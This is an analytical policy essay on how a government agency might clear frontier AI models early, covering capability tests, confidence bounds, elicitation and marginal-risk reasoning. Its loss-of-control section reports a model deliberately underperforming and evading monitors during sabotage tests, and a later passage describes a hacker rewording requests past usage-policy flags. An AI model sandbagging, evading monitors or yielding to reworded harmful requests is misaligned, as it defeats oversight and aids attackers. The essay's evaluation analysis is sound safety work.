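A model that can do AI research could help create more dangerous models faster than anyone can prepare for them. OpenAI tests for this partly with 41 real bugs from its own experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra solved 78% of them, below the company's threshold for High.

In another test, the model tries to speed up the training of a small language model on one chip. The score is the percentage reduction from the baseline training time, so halving the time scores 50%. The best human solution scores about 72%. OpenAI warns that doing well on this small exercise doesn't show that a model can run a frontier training project, which may need skills that no five-hour or one-chip test can measure.

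### Loss of control

Loss-of-control tests examine whether a model would act against its operators' wishes and whether the operators would notice. OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in simulation and counted how many times its monitors flagged serious misbehaviour. Astra received about half as many flags as GPT-5.6 Sol.

In other tests, OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors. It could deliberately underperform without detection, and it sometimes evaded the monitors while carrying out sabotage. So Astra seems better behaved than its predecessor but also better at hiding bad behaviour, and it isn't obvious how an agency should combine these findings into a single score.

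The thresholds are vaguer here too. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* groups misalignment with AI research ability as one broad type of risk. Anthropic gives an overall judgement. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from very low to low because recent incidents during cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain.

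Good behaviour in a test is weak evidence if the model can tell it is being tested. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI's November model showed more signs of recognising tests than Astra had. An agency would have a stronger reason to clear a model if it was too weak to evade its operators than if it simply had not tried to.

### Ruling danger out and measuring uplift

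Most of these tests can only rule out danger. They set a task that is easier than causing the harm but necessary for it, so a model that can't do the task presumably can't help much with the harm. OpenAI uses this reasoning for a test on predicting how changes to a protein affect its function. The task is more constrained than designing something new, so a low score may indicate limited Critical capability. A high score shows much less, because the model may still lack other skills an attacker would need.

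To find out how much a model helps people, researchers have to run a controlled trial. They randomly give some participants the model and others only the internet, set both groups the same tasks, and calculate the model's uplift as the difference between the groups' success rates.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices did biology tasks in a real laboratory, some with language models and some without. About 5.2% of the group with models completed the core series of tasks, against 6.6% of the group without, but the group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. When the results were pooled, the models made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62, so they might have reduced the novices' chances by about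 a quarter or more than doubled them.

That trial ran from June to August 2025, far longer than a 30-day hold, and still left a wide range. An agency can't realistically commission a trial for each submitted model, but it could use occasional trials to check where to set the thresholds on its quick tests, then use those tests to decide on each model.

Developers also consider whether they can rule out danger when they decide how to treat a model. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 reported that after a set of biology tests, including uplift trials, the company was "unable to rule out" the level of help that required stronger safeguards. OpenAI notes that further laboratory studies may change its conclusion that Astra is High in biology. Both companies applied the stronger safeguards despite this uncertainty.

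This is the right approach for early clearance because if a quick test can't rule out danger, the model stays in the hold without the agency having found it dangerous.

### What a low score proves

Suppose a model fails a hacking task 30 times in a row. Its true success rate might be zero, but it might also be low enough for the evaluators to have missed it by chance. If the true rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still consistent with the result at 95% confidence:

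p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model fails all of 30 independent attempts at a dangerous task, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is about 9.5%. With 300 failed attempts and no successes, the bound is about 1%, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000. Dividing three by the number of attempts approximates the bound.

Low success rates matter because attackers can make more attempts than evaluators. A model with a true success rate of 1% per attempt has a 74% chance of failing all 30 attempts in a test. An attacker who makes 500 attempts with the same model has a better than 99% chance of at least one success.

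The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent. Ten attempts at each of 30 tasks make 300 in total, but a model that fails a task once will probably fail it again. If the correlation between attempts at the same task is 0.5, those 300 attempts carry about as much information as 55 independent ones, and the bound rises from 1% to about 5%.

The clearance rule depends instead on the probability that the model is dangerous. In the earlier example, 5% of submitted models were dangerous and the tolerable probability after triage was 0.5%. Suppose a dangerous model succeeds in 10% of attempts and a harmless one never does. A dangerous model then has about a 4% chance of failing 30 times in a row, so a model that fails all 30 attempts has only a 0.2% chance of being dangerous, and the agency can clear it. If a dangerous model succeeds in 5% of attempts, the chance that a model is dangerous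 after 30 failures rises to 1.1%, and the agency needs 46 consecutive failures to get below the limit. If a dangerous model succeeds in 1% of attempts, the agency needs 234.

Scores that are low but above zero need the same care. Astra's adjusted score on published lab protocols was 45.4%, against a threshold of 54%. Because the test had only 108 questions, the upper bound on its true score is about 53%, only about one point below the threshold. This was the only High-level biology test that Astra did not pass.

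### Elicitation

All of this assumes that the evaluators got the model to do its best. If they used poor tools, gave it too little time, or let its safeguards refuse the questions, a low score reflects the test more than the model's abilities. More attempts don't fix this. For example, if there is a 10% chance that the set-up is so poor that a dangerous model could never succeed, that exceeds the limit in the example above, where triage can miss at most about 9.5% of dangerous models. The agency couldn't clear the model even after a million failed attempts.

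Several studies have measured how much scores rise with better elicitation. *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveyed techniques such as better prompts, software tools and fine-tuning (a small amount of further training), and expressed each gain as the increase in training compute that would have produced it. Most techniques gave gains equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in compute, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

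In *Measuring the Impact of Post-Training Enhancements* (2024), METR, an independent testing organisation, found that OpenAI's further training of GPT-4 had raised the model's score on METR's tasks by about 26 percentage points, similar to the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. METR's own improvements to the software around the model added about 8 points, a gain that was not statistically significant.

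Models also perform better on longer runs. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) found that raising a model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved its results by up to 59%. The gains showed no sign of levelling off, and the person running the model needed no particular skill to get them.

Budgets in actual safety tests can be much smaller. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on designing RNA sequences, it allowed the model a million tokens, worth about $50 at list prices. The people it was compared with could spend two to three hours, worth several hundred dollars at a specialist's wage. A model that lost to them under those conditions might have won with an equal budget.

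Astra's results also varied with the effort put into testing. The security firm Irregular, which tested Astra for OpenAI, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's experts saw one after 41 hours of work on the browser. The targets were different, so the two results don't contradict each other. But an agency that had only Irregular's result could easily have concluded that Astra was below Critical.

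Refusals are the simplest elicitation problem, and they alone can decide the result. On the 60 questions about tacit laboratory knowledge, Astra's scores correspond to 38 correct answers, 16 refusals and 6 wrong answers. That is 63% correct if refusals count as wrong answers, which is below the 80% threshold, and 86% if they are excluded, which is above it.

- Counting refusals as failures gives 63%, and the model appears safe.
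- Leaving them out, as the nonprofit SecureBio does in its own tests, gives 86%.
- Counting them as successes, as OpenAI does, gives 90%.

An agency that used raw scores would be more likely to clear a model that refused to answer the test questions. Evaluators can avoid this by testing a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has trained not to refuse. OpenAI used one for its Critical-level biology tests. The helpful-only version doesn't always score higher. On the protein test it scored 0.35, while the ordinary Astra scored 0.40. OpenAI reported the higher score, which is a sensible practice when the goal is to rule out danger.

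An agency has to test the right version of a product. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for cyber and biology and is open to everyone, while vetted organisations can apply for Mythos. Testing only Fable would measure the model's ability and the safeguards together, so the agency would not know what a user who got round the safeguards could do.

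### Safety margins

OpenAI calls its results a "lower bound" on what Astra can do, since better prompts, more training or longer runs might bring out more capability. The usual remedy is to set the clearance threshold some way below the level that experts consider dangerous.

Suppose experts think a model becomes dangerous when it can solve 50% of the tasks in a test. In the agency's records, full review often raises a model's score by up to 15 points over its triage score, because evaluators have time to improve their tools. With 400 tasks, sampling error adds about 4 points. The agency should then clear only models with triage scores below 31%.

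The 15-point margin would be a guess at first. The agency could later base it on evidence by giving a full review to some models that pass triage and recording how far their scores rise. Open-weight models would need a larger margin, because users can keep fine-tuning them for years after the test.

Google uses such a margin. According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' documents, Google reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached its alert threshold for cyber ability but not its Critical Capability Level, the point at which Google considers the risk of severe harm heightened unless further protections are added. Google DeepMind (2025) describes such tests as early warnings. In April 2026, it added a further set of "tracked" levels in some domains.

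A two-level system would suit a hold well. Reaching the alert level would trigger the hold, and the agency could end it early if closer testing showed that the model was clearly below the critical level. With a single threshold, as under Executive Order 14409, a result below the threshold can't be a ground for ending the hold early, because a model below it would never have been held.

### Which thresholds the leading models have crossed

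OpenAI's models crossed two new thresholds in the second half of 2026. OpenAI rated all three GPT-5.6 models, including Luna, the smallest, High in both cyber and biology. Before Astra's release, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in its next model, and by September it had concluded that Astra was Critical. Mowshowitz quotes the GPT-6.2 models' ratings from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November.

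| OpenAI model | Public release | Biology and chemistry | Cyber | AI self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | July 2026 | High | High | Below High |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | High | Critical | Below High |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November 2026 | High | Critical | Below High |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | High | Critical | High |

Anthropic uses different levels. It judged that Mythos 5.1 reaches CB-1, the level at which a model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It thinks, "with some uncertainty", that the model falls short of CB-2, the level at which a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon.

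These are the companies' own judgements, and the High ratings in biology are partly precautionary. Governments have published less. The NSA's benchmark is classified, and in its public report on Mythos Preview, AISI gave success rates but did not say whether the model had crossed a threshold.

Many tests have also become too easy to measure the most capable models. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench even at its lowest reasoning setting. OpenAI has retired both of the tests it used for the High level in cyber and is considering retiring two of the four High-level biology tests. Anthropic had the same problem in April. *Section 2*, a set of notes on the Mythos Preview system card, reports that the model saturated many of the company's concrete tests and that Anthropic now relies less on ruling capabilities in or out and more on overall judgement.

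Saturation is a much smaller problem for early clearance than for measuring the most capable models. If nearly every strong model gets full marks on an old hacking test, a model that scores 20% on it is probably weak. So an agency should keep the tests that developers retire. They are inexpensive to run, evaluators already know their faults, and they are well suited to identifying models that need little further examination.

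Choosing the threshold is harder. If it were set at OpenAI's High level, the agency could not have cleared even Luna, while a threshold at Critical would have let it clear the whole GPT-5.6 family, which officials had asked OpenAI to restrict because it was so capable. High is the better threshold for quick clearance because above it a model's safety depends on its safeguards, and judging those is a separate task from measuring ability.

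The models that could pass are therefore mostly behind the frontier. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, might be worth testing, since Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states that the model does not advance the company's capability frontier. But a model weaker than the best one can still reach a threshold, as Luna shows. A model's overall ability also doesn't determine its ability at each skill. Anthropic found Claude Opus 5 no more capable overall than Fable 5, yet comparable to Mythos 5 at AI research.

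### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic's threshold for AI research is unusual because the company can cross it without any particular model doing so. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet it. The first is for a model to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve as much in one year as they previously would have in two. In the second case, automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the speedup, and further acceleration must look likely.

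On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, in an amendment to the filing for its stock-market listing. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, and said it had not relied on observations of current models. The day before, its system card for Mythos 5.2 had reported that the model itself did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

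METR (2026), an outside evaluator, agreed, judging Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. It based this September judgment on access to the model and information that Anthropic supplied, and later examined far more internal evidence for a separate report on the company.

The case for acting on expectations is that test scores show faster progress only after the research behind it is done. Observed numbers can also leave it unclear whether a developer has crossed a threshold, as in the earlier dispute over Anthropic's August risk report. The public version put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR calculated that figures in the private version implied 1.97, but nobody can measure the pace of research accurately enough to distinguish that from 2. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic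 had crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned against that view.

However, outsiders can check an observation more easily than a forecast. Zinner notes that the filing does not name specific models or give the size or timing of the expected acceleration. METR saw some of the forecasts but could not report them because Anthropic redacted them to avoid helping competitors.

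An agency shouldn't use a company-wide threshold to decide on a single release, because every Anthropic model would now fail, including small ones that don't speed up research. But the determination is a good reason to treat test results as valid for less time. If a developer expects to make two years of progress in one year, a safety margin meant to last a year may last only six months.

### Secret and published benchmarks

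A published benchmark can end up in a model's training data, so that the model recalls answers instead of working them out. On one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different, already published flaw and used that. OpenAI thinks such recall may have inflated Astra's score. It built a new version of the benchmark using only flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this version, and it found two previously unknown flaws.

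This kind of leak usually makes early clearance more cautious, because an inflated score keeps a harmless model in the hold rather than releasing a dangerous one. The more worrying objection to publishing is that a developer would know exactly which tasks its model had to fail for early clearance.

Keeping a test secret also means that fewer people can find its mistakes. OpenAI discovered that some problems in one of its AI research tests were impossible to solve under the test conditions. An error like that makes every model look weaker than it is, and in a clearance test it could let a dangerous model through. OpenAI also found that the grader in SEC-bench Pro, a public hacking benchmark, could not reliably identify which flaw a model had used. It fixed the grader and told the maintainers, which it could do only because the benchmark was public.

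The Federation of American Scientists makes a related criticism of the American order. The NSA both sets the secret standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch its errors. The Federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MITRE's and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the process. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI developers. Using them would add time, which is a drawback in a 30-day hold, but they could check the benchmark before any model arrived.

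A reasonable compromise is to publish the topics covered, the scoring rules, the clearance threshold and some sample tasks, but keep the scored tasks secret. Developers already build tests from private material. SRE-Bench, a test of reverse-engineering unfamiliar software, uses 19 programs written for it. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a biology test based on 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics.

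A test with 21 items is too small to support a tight bound on a model's ability, even if it stays secret, and new private experiments are expensive. An agency could use a large public test to screen out strong models and a smaller secret one to confirm that the remaining models are weak.

### Cyber ability alone or a broader set

In Rosen and O'Brien's collection of reactions to the American order, Theo Bearman argues that the government should consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and the acceleration of AI research, as well as cyber ability.

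The strongest argument for using a cyber test alone is that hacking tests have clear outcomes that a computer can check, while biology tests depend on experts' opinions and loss-of-control tests have hardly any agreed thresholds. If dangerous abilities rose together, a good cyber test might also serve as a rough test for the other abilities.

Hacking and biology capabilities don't rise together closely enough for a test of one to stand in for a test of the other. Astra solved 10 of 22 challenges in one of OpenAI's internal hacking tests, where GPT-5.6 Sol had solved one. But the two models' biology results were nearly the same, with correlations of 0.528 for Astra and 0.529 for Sol on the virus-shell test, and scores of 65.9% and 66.5% on SecureBio's human-pathogen test. A specialised biology model could show the opposite pattern, with no hacking ability but serious potential for harm.

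Every added test is another chance for a harmless model to fail, but the agency doesn't have to run every test on every model. It could require a biology test for any model that can answer scientific questions and skip it for one that only generates images. For general-purpose models, it should require low scores in every domain where misuse could cause mass harm, and it should count a missing test against clearance just as it would a high score.

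## Clearing on marginal risk

A model that scores above a capability threshold may still have a small marginal risk, meaning it adds little danger, if attackers already have tools that work just as well. Comparing two models' abilities isn't enough to judge this, because a new model can add harm just by being cheaper than its rivals.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues developed the marginal-risk argument for open-weight models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). Other researchers had shown that a language model could give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics. Kapoor and colleagues answered that this information was already on the internet, so the finding did not show that releasing the model made anyone less safe.

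### How to assess it

One method for assessing marginal risk starts with a particular threat, including who would carry it out and how. The assessor then works out how much of this harm already happens without the model and how well existing defences work. Once this baseline is established, the assessor estimates how much the model adds to the risk and how easily defenders could adapt, stating the assumptions behind each estimate.

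Kapoor and colleagues applied this approach to sexualised images of real people made without their consent, and judged the marginal risk of open-weight models to be considerable. People had long made such images with Photoshop, and users of one Telegram bot had made more than 100,000 of them. The main defence was for online platforms to take the images down. But open-weight models let people with no skill make images of a specific person, and users could easily remove the safeguards. Because the models ran on ordinary phones and laptops, nobody could withdraw them.

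Kapoor and colleagues reached the opposite verdict on finding software flaws. Attackers had used automated tools to find flaws for years, defenders could use the same tools to find and fix them, and there was no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open-weight models. When Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against their method, they found six incomplete. Those studies had not shown how much of the risk came from the models, though the risk could still have been large.

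Kapoor and colleagues warn that the method is not a complete guide to release decisions, because it leaves out the benefits of a release and what is lost by withholding one. The clearance rule p × H < C partly fills this gap, since C is the cost of delay. The method also can't account for dangers nobody has thought of. This limitation matters more for early clearance, because full review is partly meant to find such dangers.

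### What two extra attacks a year amount to

Suppose criminals make 200 attempts a year to break into hospital networks, and eight (4%) succeed. After a new model comes out, ten of 200 (5%) succeed. The model's developer could describe the two extra attacks as a rise of one percentage point in the success rate, while a critic could describe them as a 25% increase in successful attacks.

The agency should use the number of extra attacks and the harm each one does, in line with the advice from Koessler and colleagues to state added risk in absolute terms. The rise from 4% to 5% sounds trivial as "one point" and alarming as "a quarter more", but neither description shows how much harm the release does. With 20,000 attempts a year, that rise would add 200 attacks. With 200 attempts a year and a rise from 0.04% to 0.05%, the increase would still be a quarter, but it would add one attack every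 50 years.

If each successful attack costs $5 million, the release adds $10 million of harm a year, or about $550,000 over the 20 days left in the hold. That is far less than the $50 million cost of delay in the earlier example, so the agency should clear the model if the estimate is right.

But the estimate could be badly wrong. Suppose there is some chance that the true success rate with the new model is 40%, which would mean 72 extra attacks a year and $360 million of harm, and that full review would discover this in time for the developer to prevent it. The agency should then keep the hold if it puts that chance above about 14% ($50 million divided by $360 million). The decision depends much more on how sure the agency is of its estimate than on whether the release adds two attacks or three.

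Evaluators would need about 6,700 test attempts with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 4% and 5%. Crime statistics would not reliably show this difference after release, because with 200 attempts a year, the number of successes typically varies by nearly three from chance alone, which is more than the increase the agency is looking for.

### Choosing the baseline

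The answer also depends on what the agency compares the model with. Suppose that 1% of the 200 attempts, or two attacks a year, would succeed if attackers had no AI. The new model then adds eight attacks a year compared with a world without AI, but only two compared with the models already available. If a rival released an equally useful model last week, the new model may add none.

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists several baselines in use, including human performance, the models available in an earlier year, the developer's own previous model and a competitor's model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers' policies are inconsistent about which baseline applies. Koessler and colleagues add that it's unclear whether a company should include its own earlier models in the baseline.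 Including them means each release makes the next one look safer.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses historical rates, case studies and expert reviews to estimate the risk without language models, then adds the models' effect. This method suits crimes with a long record but works less well for loss of control, which has no historical rate to use as a baseline.

The right baseline for predicting the effect of one release is the set of tools attackers will have without it. That baseline can't show how much risk all the releases have added together, so an agency also needs to estimate the total increase in risk since a fixed date.

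### Rivals' releases in developers' frameworks

Some developers already use the marginal-risk argument to decide how strong their safeguards must be. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025 referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models.

OpenAI's clause has the most conditions. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also announce the change publicly, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

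The clause dates from April 2025. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* shows that the company was still applying the framework in September 2026, but the rewrite that Constantin reported in August may remove the clause.

Anthropic's May 2025 policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. It also promised to acknowledge the overall risk and to press the US government to regulate. It has since replaced that version.

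Version 3.0 of Google's framework, which the company has since replaced, went further by allowing marginal risk relative to competitors to justify deploying a model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* lowered Google's score for defining its risk tolerance partly because of this change.

Meta's 2025 framework sets a much stricter test of causation. A model reaches the critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, this test would exclude a model that made an existing kind of catastrophe much more likely, as well as both of two equally dangerous models released on the same day. Microsoft and Amazon simply ask how much a model helps beyond the tools people already have.

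The wording of these policies is too unstable to base a government rule on. *Silent Revision* (2026), which tracks changes to developers' frameworks, reports that one developer changed the consequence of a "high" risk rating from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

To use a rival's release as a justification, a developer has to show that the rival's model is as dangerous as its own, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own safeguards would not raise the total risk. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can do this, since they rarely know what safeguards a competitor uses. A government that had tested both models could judge these claims much better. But its approval could do more damage, because every developer would learn that the weakest safeguards on the market were good enough. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer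 would only slow the decline in safeguards, since every developer could still choose safeguards slightly stronger than the weakest.

Other industries use comparisons more carefully. A principle in European transport regulation requires a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art, so the comparison is with good practice. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax safety measures because a competitor had killed more people.

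### The American exclusion of open-weight models

Three people familiar with the unpublished American framework confirmed to POLITICO that it exempts open-weight models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). Axios' sources said the text also explicitly rules out any reading that would restrict open models after their release.

Neither report gives the administration's reasons. Marginal risk could be one. Dahlkamp and colleagues note that open models did not yet match the best American models, so holding the open models might have prevented little harm. Competition with China could be another, since Chinese developers release many of the leading open models and a voluntary American hold would mainly slow American companies.

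The exclusion may make little difference for now. The framework reportedly covers only state-of-the-art models, so a weaker open model would not be subject to the hold anyway. The exclusion would matter once an open model reached the state of the art, but the marginal-risk argument for it would then fail. Such a release would give everyone an ability that had been available only through companies able to monitor its use, and nobody could undo the release.

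*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes a more sensible division. Open models well below the closed frontier would get a simplified evaluation, and those level with it would get a standard one. Those ahead of it would get the most intensive testing before release, outside audits, and continuing monitoring afterwards. The framework also warns that a comparison on release day doesn't show how much harm will follow, because users can later remove an open model's safeguards by fine-tuning.

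### How small increases add up

If an agency always compares a new model with the models already released, each clearance raises the baseline for the next. Suppose it clears any model that adds no more than two successful attacks a year. If the yearly total starts at 8, ten releases that each add two raise it to 28. If the limit is instead a 25% increase per release, ten releases at the limit raise the total to about 75. In both cases, the agency accepts a combined increase that it would have refused from a single model.

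*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* warns that using existing models as the baseline could make total risk grow exponentially, as it does here under the percentage limit. It objects most strongly to clearing each open-weight model by comparison with the last, which it calls a "slippery slope". A blog post, *Marginal risk is BS*, points out that a developer can reduce the risk each release adds, without slowing down, by making smaller releases more often. If ten companies each add 1% a month, the total rises by about 10% a month.

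A commenter on that post showed how easy it becomes to pass a test of marginal risk when the existing danger is severe. Suppose each developer has an 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone, each such AI has only a 10% chance of being safe, and the first one built decides the outcome. With two developers, the chance of catastrophe is 86.4%. A third raises it to 89.3%, a marginal risk of less than three percentage points, mainly because the other two already make catastrophe so likely.

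An agency could limit the accumulation by capping the total increase since a fixed date. If the cap were ten extra attacks a year, five models could each add two, and a sixth that added any would need full review. The sixth developer could fairly complain that its model was no worse than the other five, but a rule that ignored what earlier releases had added could not limit the total harm to the public.

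### When a substitute is not a full substitute

A similar model elsewhere makes a release harmless only if attackers would otherwise have used that model. Williams and colleagues point out that attackers may not know about it or may find it hard to switch to. Attackers may also do more harm with two models than with either alone, for example by using one to plan an attack and the other to write the code.

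For some harms, the availability of similar models barely reduces the risk that a new one adds. If two chatbots give dangerous medical advice, the second harms people who never used the first. If each of two models independently has a 1% chance of escaping human control, releasing both makes the chance of at least one escape nearly 2%.

The substitute may also become unavailable, as two of Anthropic's models did under export controls in June 2026. A developer can also withdraw a hosted model for commercial reasons. If an agency clears an open-weight model because a hosted model is just as useful to attackers, and the hosted model's developer withdraws it a month later, the open-weight model may add two attacks a year for as long as people use it, even though the agency counted its marginal risk as zero. An agency should therefore count only substitutes that are likely to last as long as the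 new model, which are mostly ordinary software and models whose weights are already public.

### Cheap models and the British evidence

A model that is no more capable than existing ones can still cause more harm if it is cheap and easy to use, because attackers can make more attempts and people who previously lacked the money or skill can join them.

| Situation | Attempts a year | Success rate | Successful attacks | Added |
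|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | 200 | 4% | 8 | – |
| More capable model | 200 | 5% | 10 | 2 |
| Cheaper model | 1,000 | 4% | 40 | 32 |
| Cheaper, slightly worse model | 1,000 | 3% | 30 | 22 |

A test of ability would clear both cheaper models, even though they add far more attacks than the capable one. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) avoids this mistake by defining marginal risk to include both the threats AI introduces and those it amplifies.

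Something like this now seems to be happening. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were running automated hacking software, originally written for testing defences, with "cheap, capable open models" or with hosted models bought through illegal resellers. The NCSC found that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and that the AI agents' tools offered nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get. But the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent.

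This is good evidence that a clearance rule should not look only for new abilities, but weaker evidence about how much any particular model added, because Martin's account does not count the attacks and the hacking software and the models contributed together. Three weeks earlier, Martin (2026) had reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the surge in newly discovered flaws.

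New abilities still matter. In December, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* warned that progress in frontier models was changing the risks for every organisation.

The British report also shows how quickly a marginal-risk estimate can go out of date. When Kapoor and colleagues judged the risk from automated flaw-finding to be low in 2024, they assumed defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them. By November 2026, David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, expected AI to help attackers more than defenders, at least in the short term. A model cleared in 2024 could therefore have become more dangerous without changing, because attackers had better software to run it with.

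### The case for clearing anyway

The best reply to these objections is that holding back one supplier's model achieves little when attackers can use another's. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a hacker of doubtful skill who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, the hacker reworded the request and carried on. Uren thinks the same person could now do as well with Qwen 3.6, an open model that runs on the user's own computer. If so, a 30-day hold on another hosted model of similar ability would protect almost nobody.

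The reply is convincing for what Uren calls "workaday hacking", but less so for the most advanced attacks. Uren concedes that Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open model, was worse at finding and exploiting flaws than the leading closed models of the time. But MLex's *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* reported a warning from AISI that open models could soon have hacking abilities similar to those of Mythos. Until attackers can get an equivalent, though, restricting the best models still denies them some capabilities.

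A release can also help defenders. Nearly everything the NCSC had seen was preventable with good security practice, and AI can help organisations find what they have neglected. The UK government's *When AI leaves the lab* reports that officials spent £13,000 on model use over a month to find weaknesses across nine government organisations, or about £1,400 each. They fixed all the critical ones and found no sign that anyone had exploited them. If a new model helped hospitals reduce attackers' success rate from 4% to 3.5%, its release would prevent one successful attack a year. But defenders still have to check and repair what the model finds, and the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* cautions that they can't use AI the way attackers can.

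Supporters can also reply to the objection about rising baselines that refusing a tenth model doesn't remove the first nine, so a strict rule for newcomers may leave the public nearly as exposed while denying it a useful product. This is true, and it is a reason to count the first nine models' effects honestly and spend more on defence, but it doesn't justify letting each new release raise the limit for the next.

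Low marginal risk alone could therefore justify clearing a hosted model early when an open-weight model that is at least as capable, cheap and easy to use is already public. The agency would have to compare the models separately for each threat, and the total increase in risk since the agency's fixed date would have to be below the cap. The agency would also need to prepare its baselines before any model arrived, because working out how many attacks succeed today could easily take longer than a 30-day hold.

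## Saving evaluators' time by triage

Triage could also give the government's own evaluators more time for models that are more worrying. The time saved depends on how quickly they can triage a model and how many models they can clear. They may not need the saving if there are enough evaluators.

### How scarce evaluators are

The United States has few evaluators. CAISI, which the administration recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), gets $10 million a year, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). That is about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, AISI. In July, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's, counting a temporary loan to CAISI, and its staff at more than three times CAISI's.

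The think tank IFP estimates that a technical employee at CAISI costs about $350,000 a year in total. With IFP's allowances for overhead, contracts and computing, $10 million would pay for about 22 people. Testing new American models is only part of their work. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists writing security guidelines, assessing foreign models and representing American interests abroad among the center's duties. IFP's plan for a fully equipped center would cost $84 million a year, and monitoring AI and running evaluations make up only about a quarter of the cost of its four main lines of work.

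The White House has asked Congress for $27 million for CAISI for the 2027 fiscal year, close to what IFP thinks a limited version of the center would need. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to establish CAISI in law, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Obernolte offered an amendment for that amount in the summer but withdrew it because, FedScoop reports, nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need. Transformer instead attributes the withdrawal to a House rule that capped the figure at $20 million.

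Losing managers has probably hurt CAISI as much as lacking money. In April the White House removed the center's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. The next director resigned within months, and the center has had no permanent leader since. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, partly because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

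AISI's record gives some idea of what a better-funded body can do. It evaluated over 30 models between November 2023 and December 2025, or about 15 a year, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). CAISI has no comparable public count. Transformer reports that the administration stopped it from publishing model assessments in June, and the recent assessments on NIST's website are of Chinese models.

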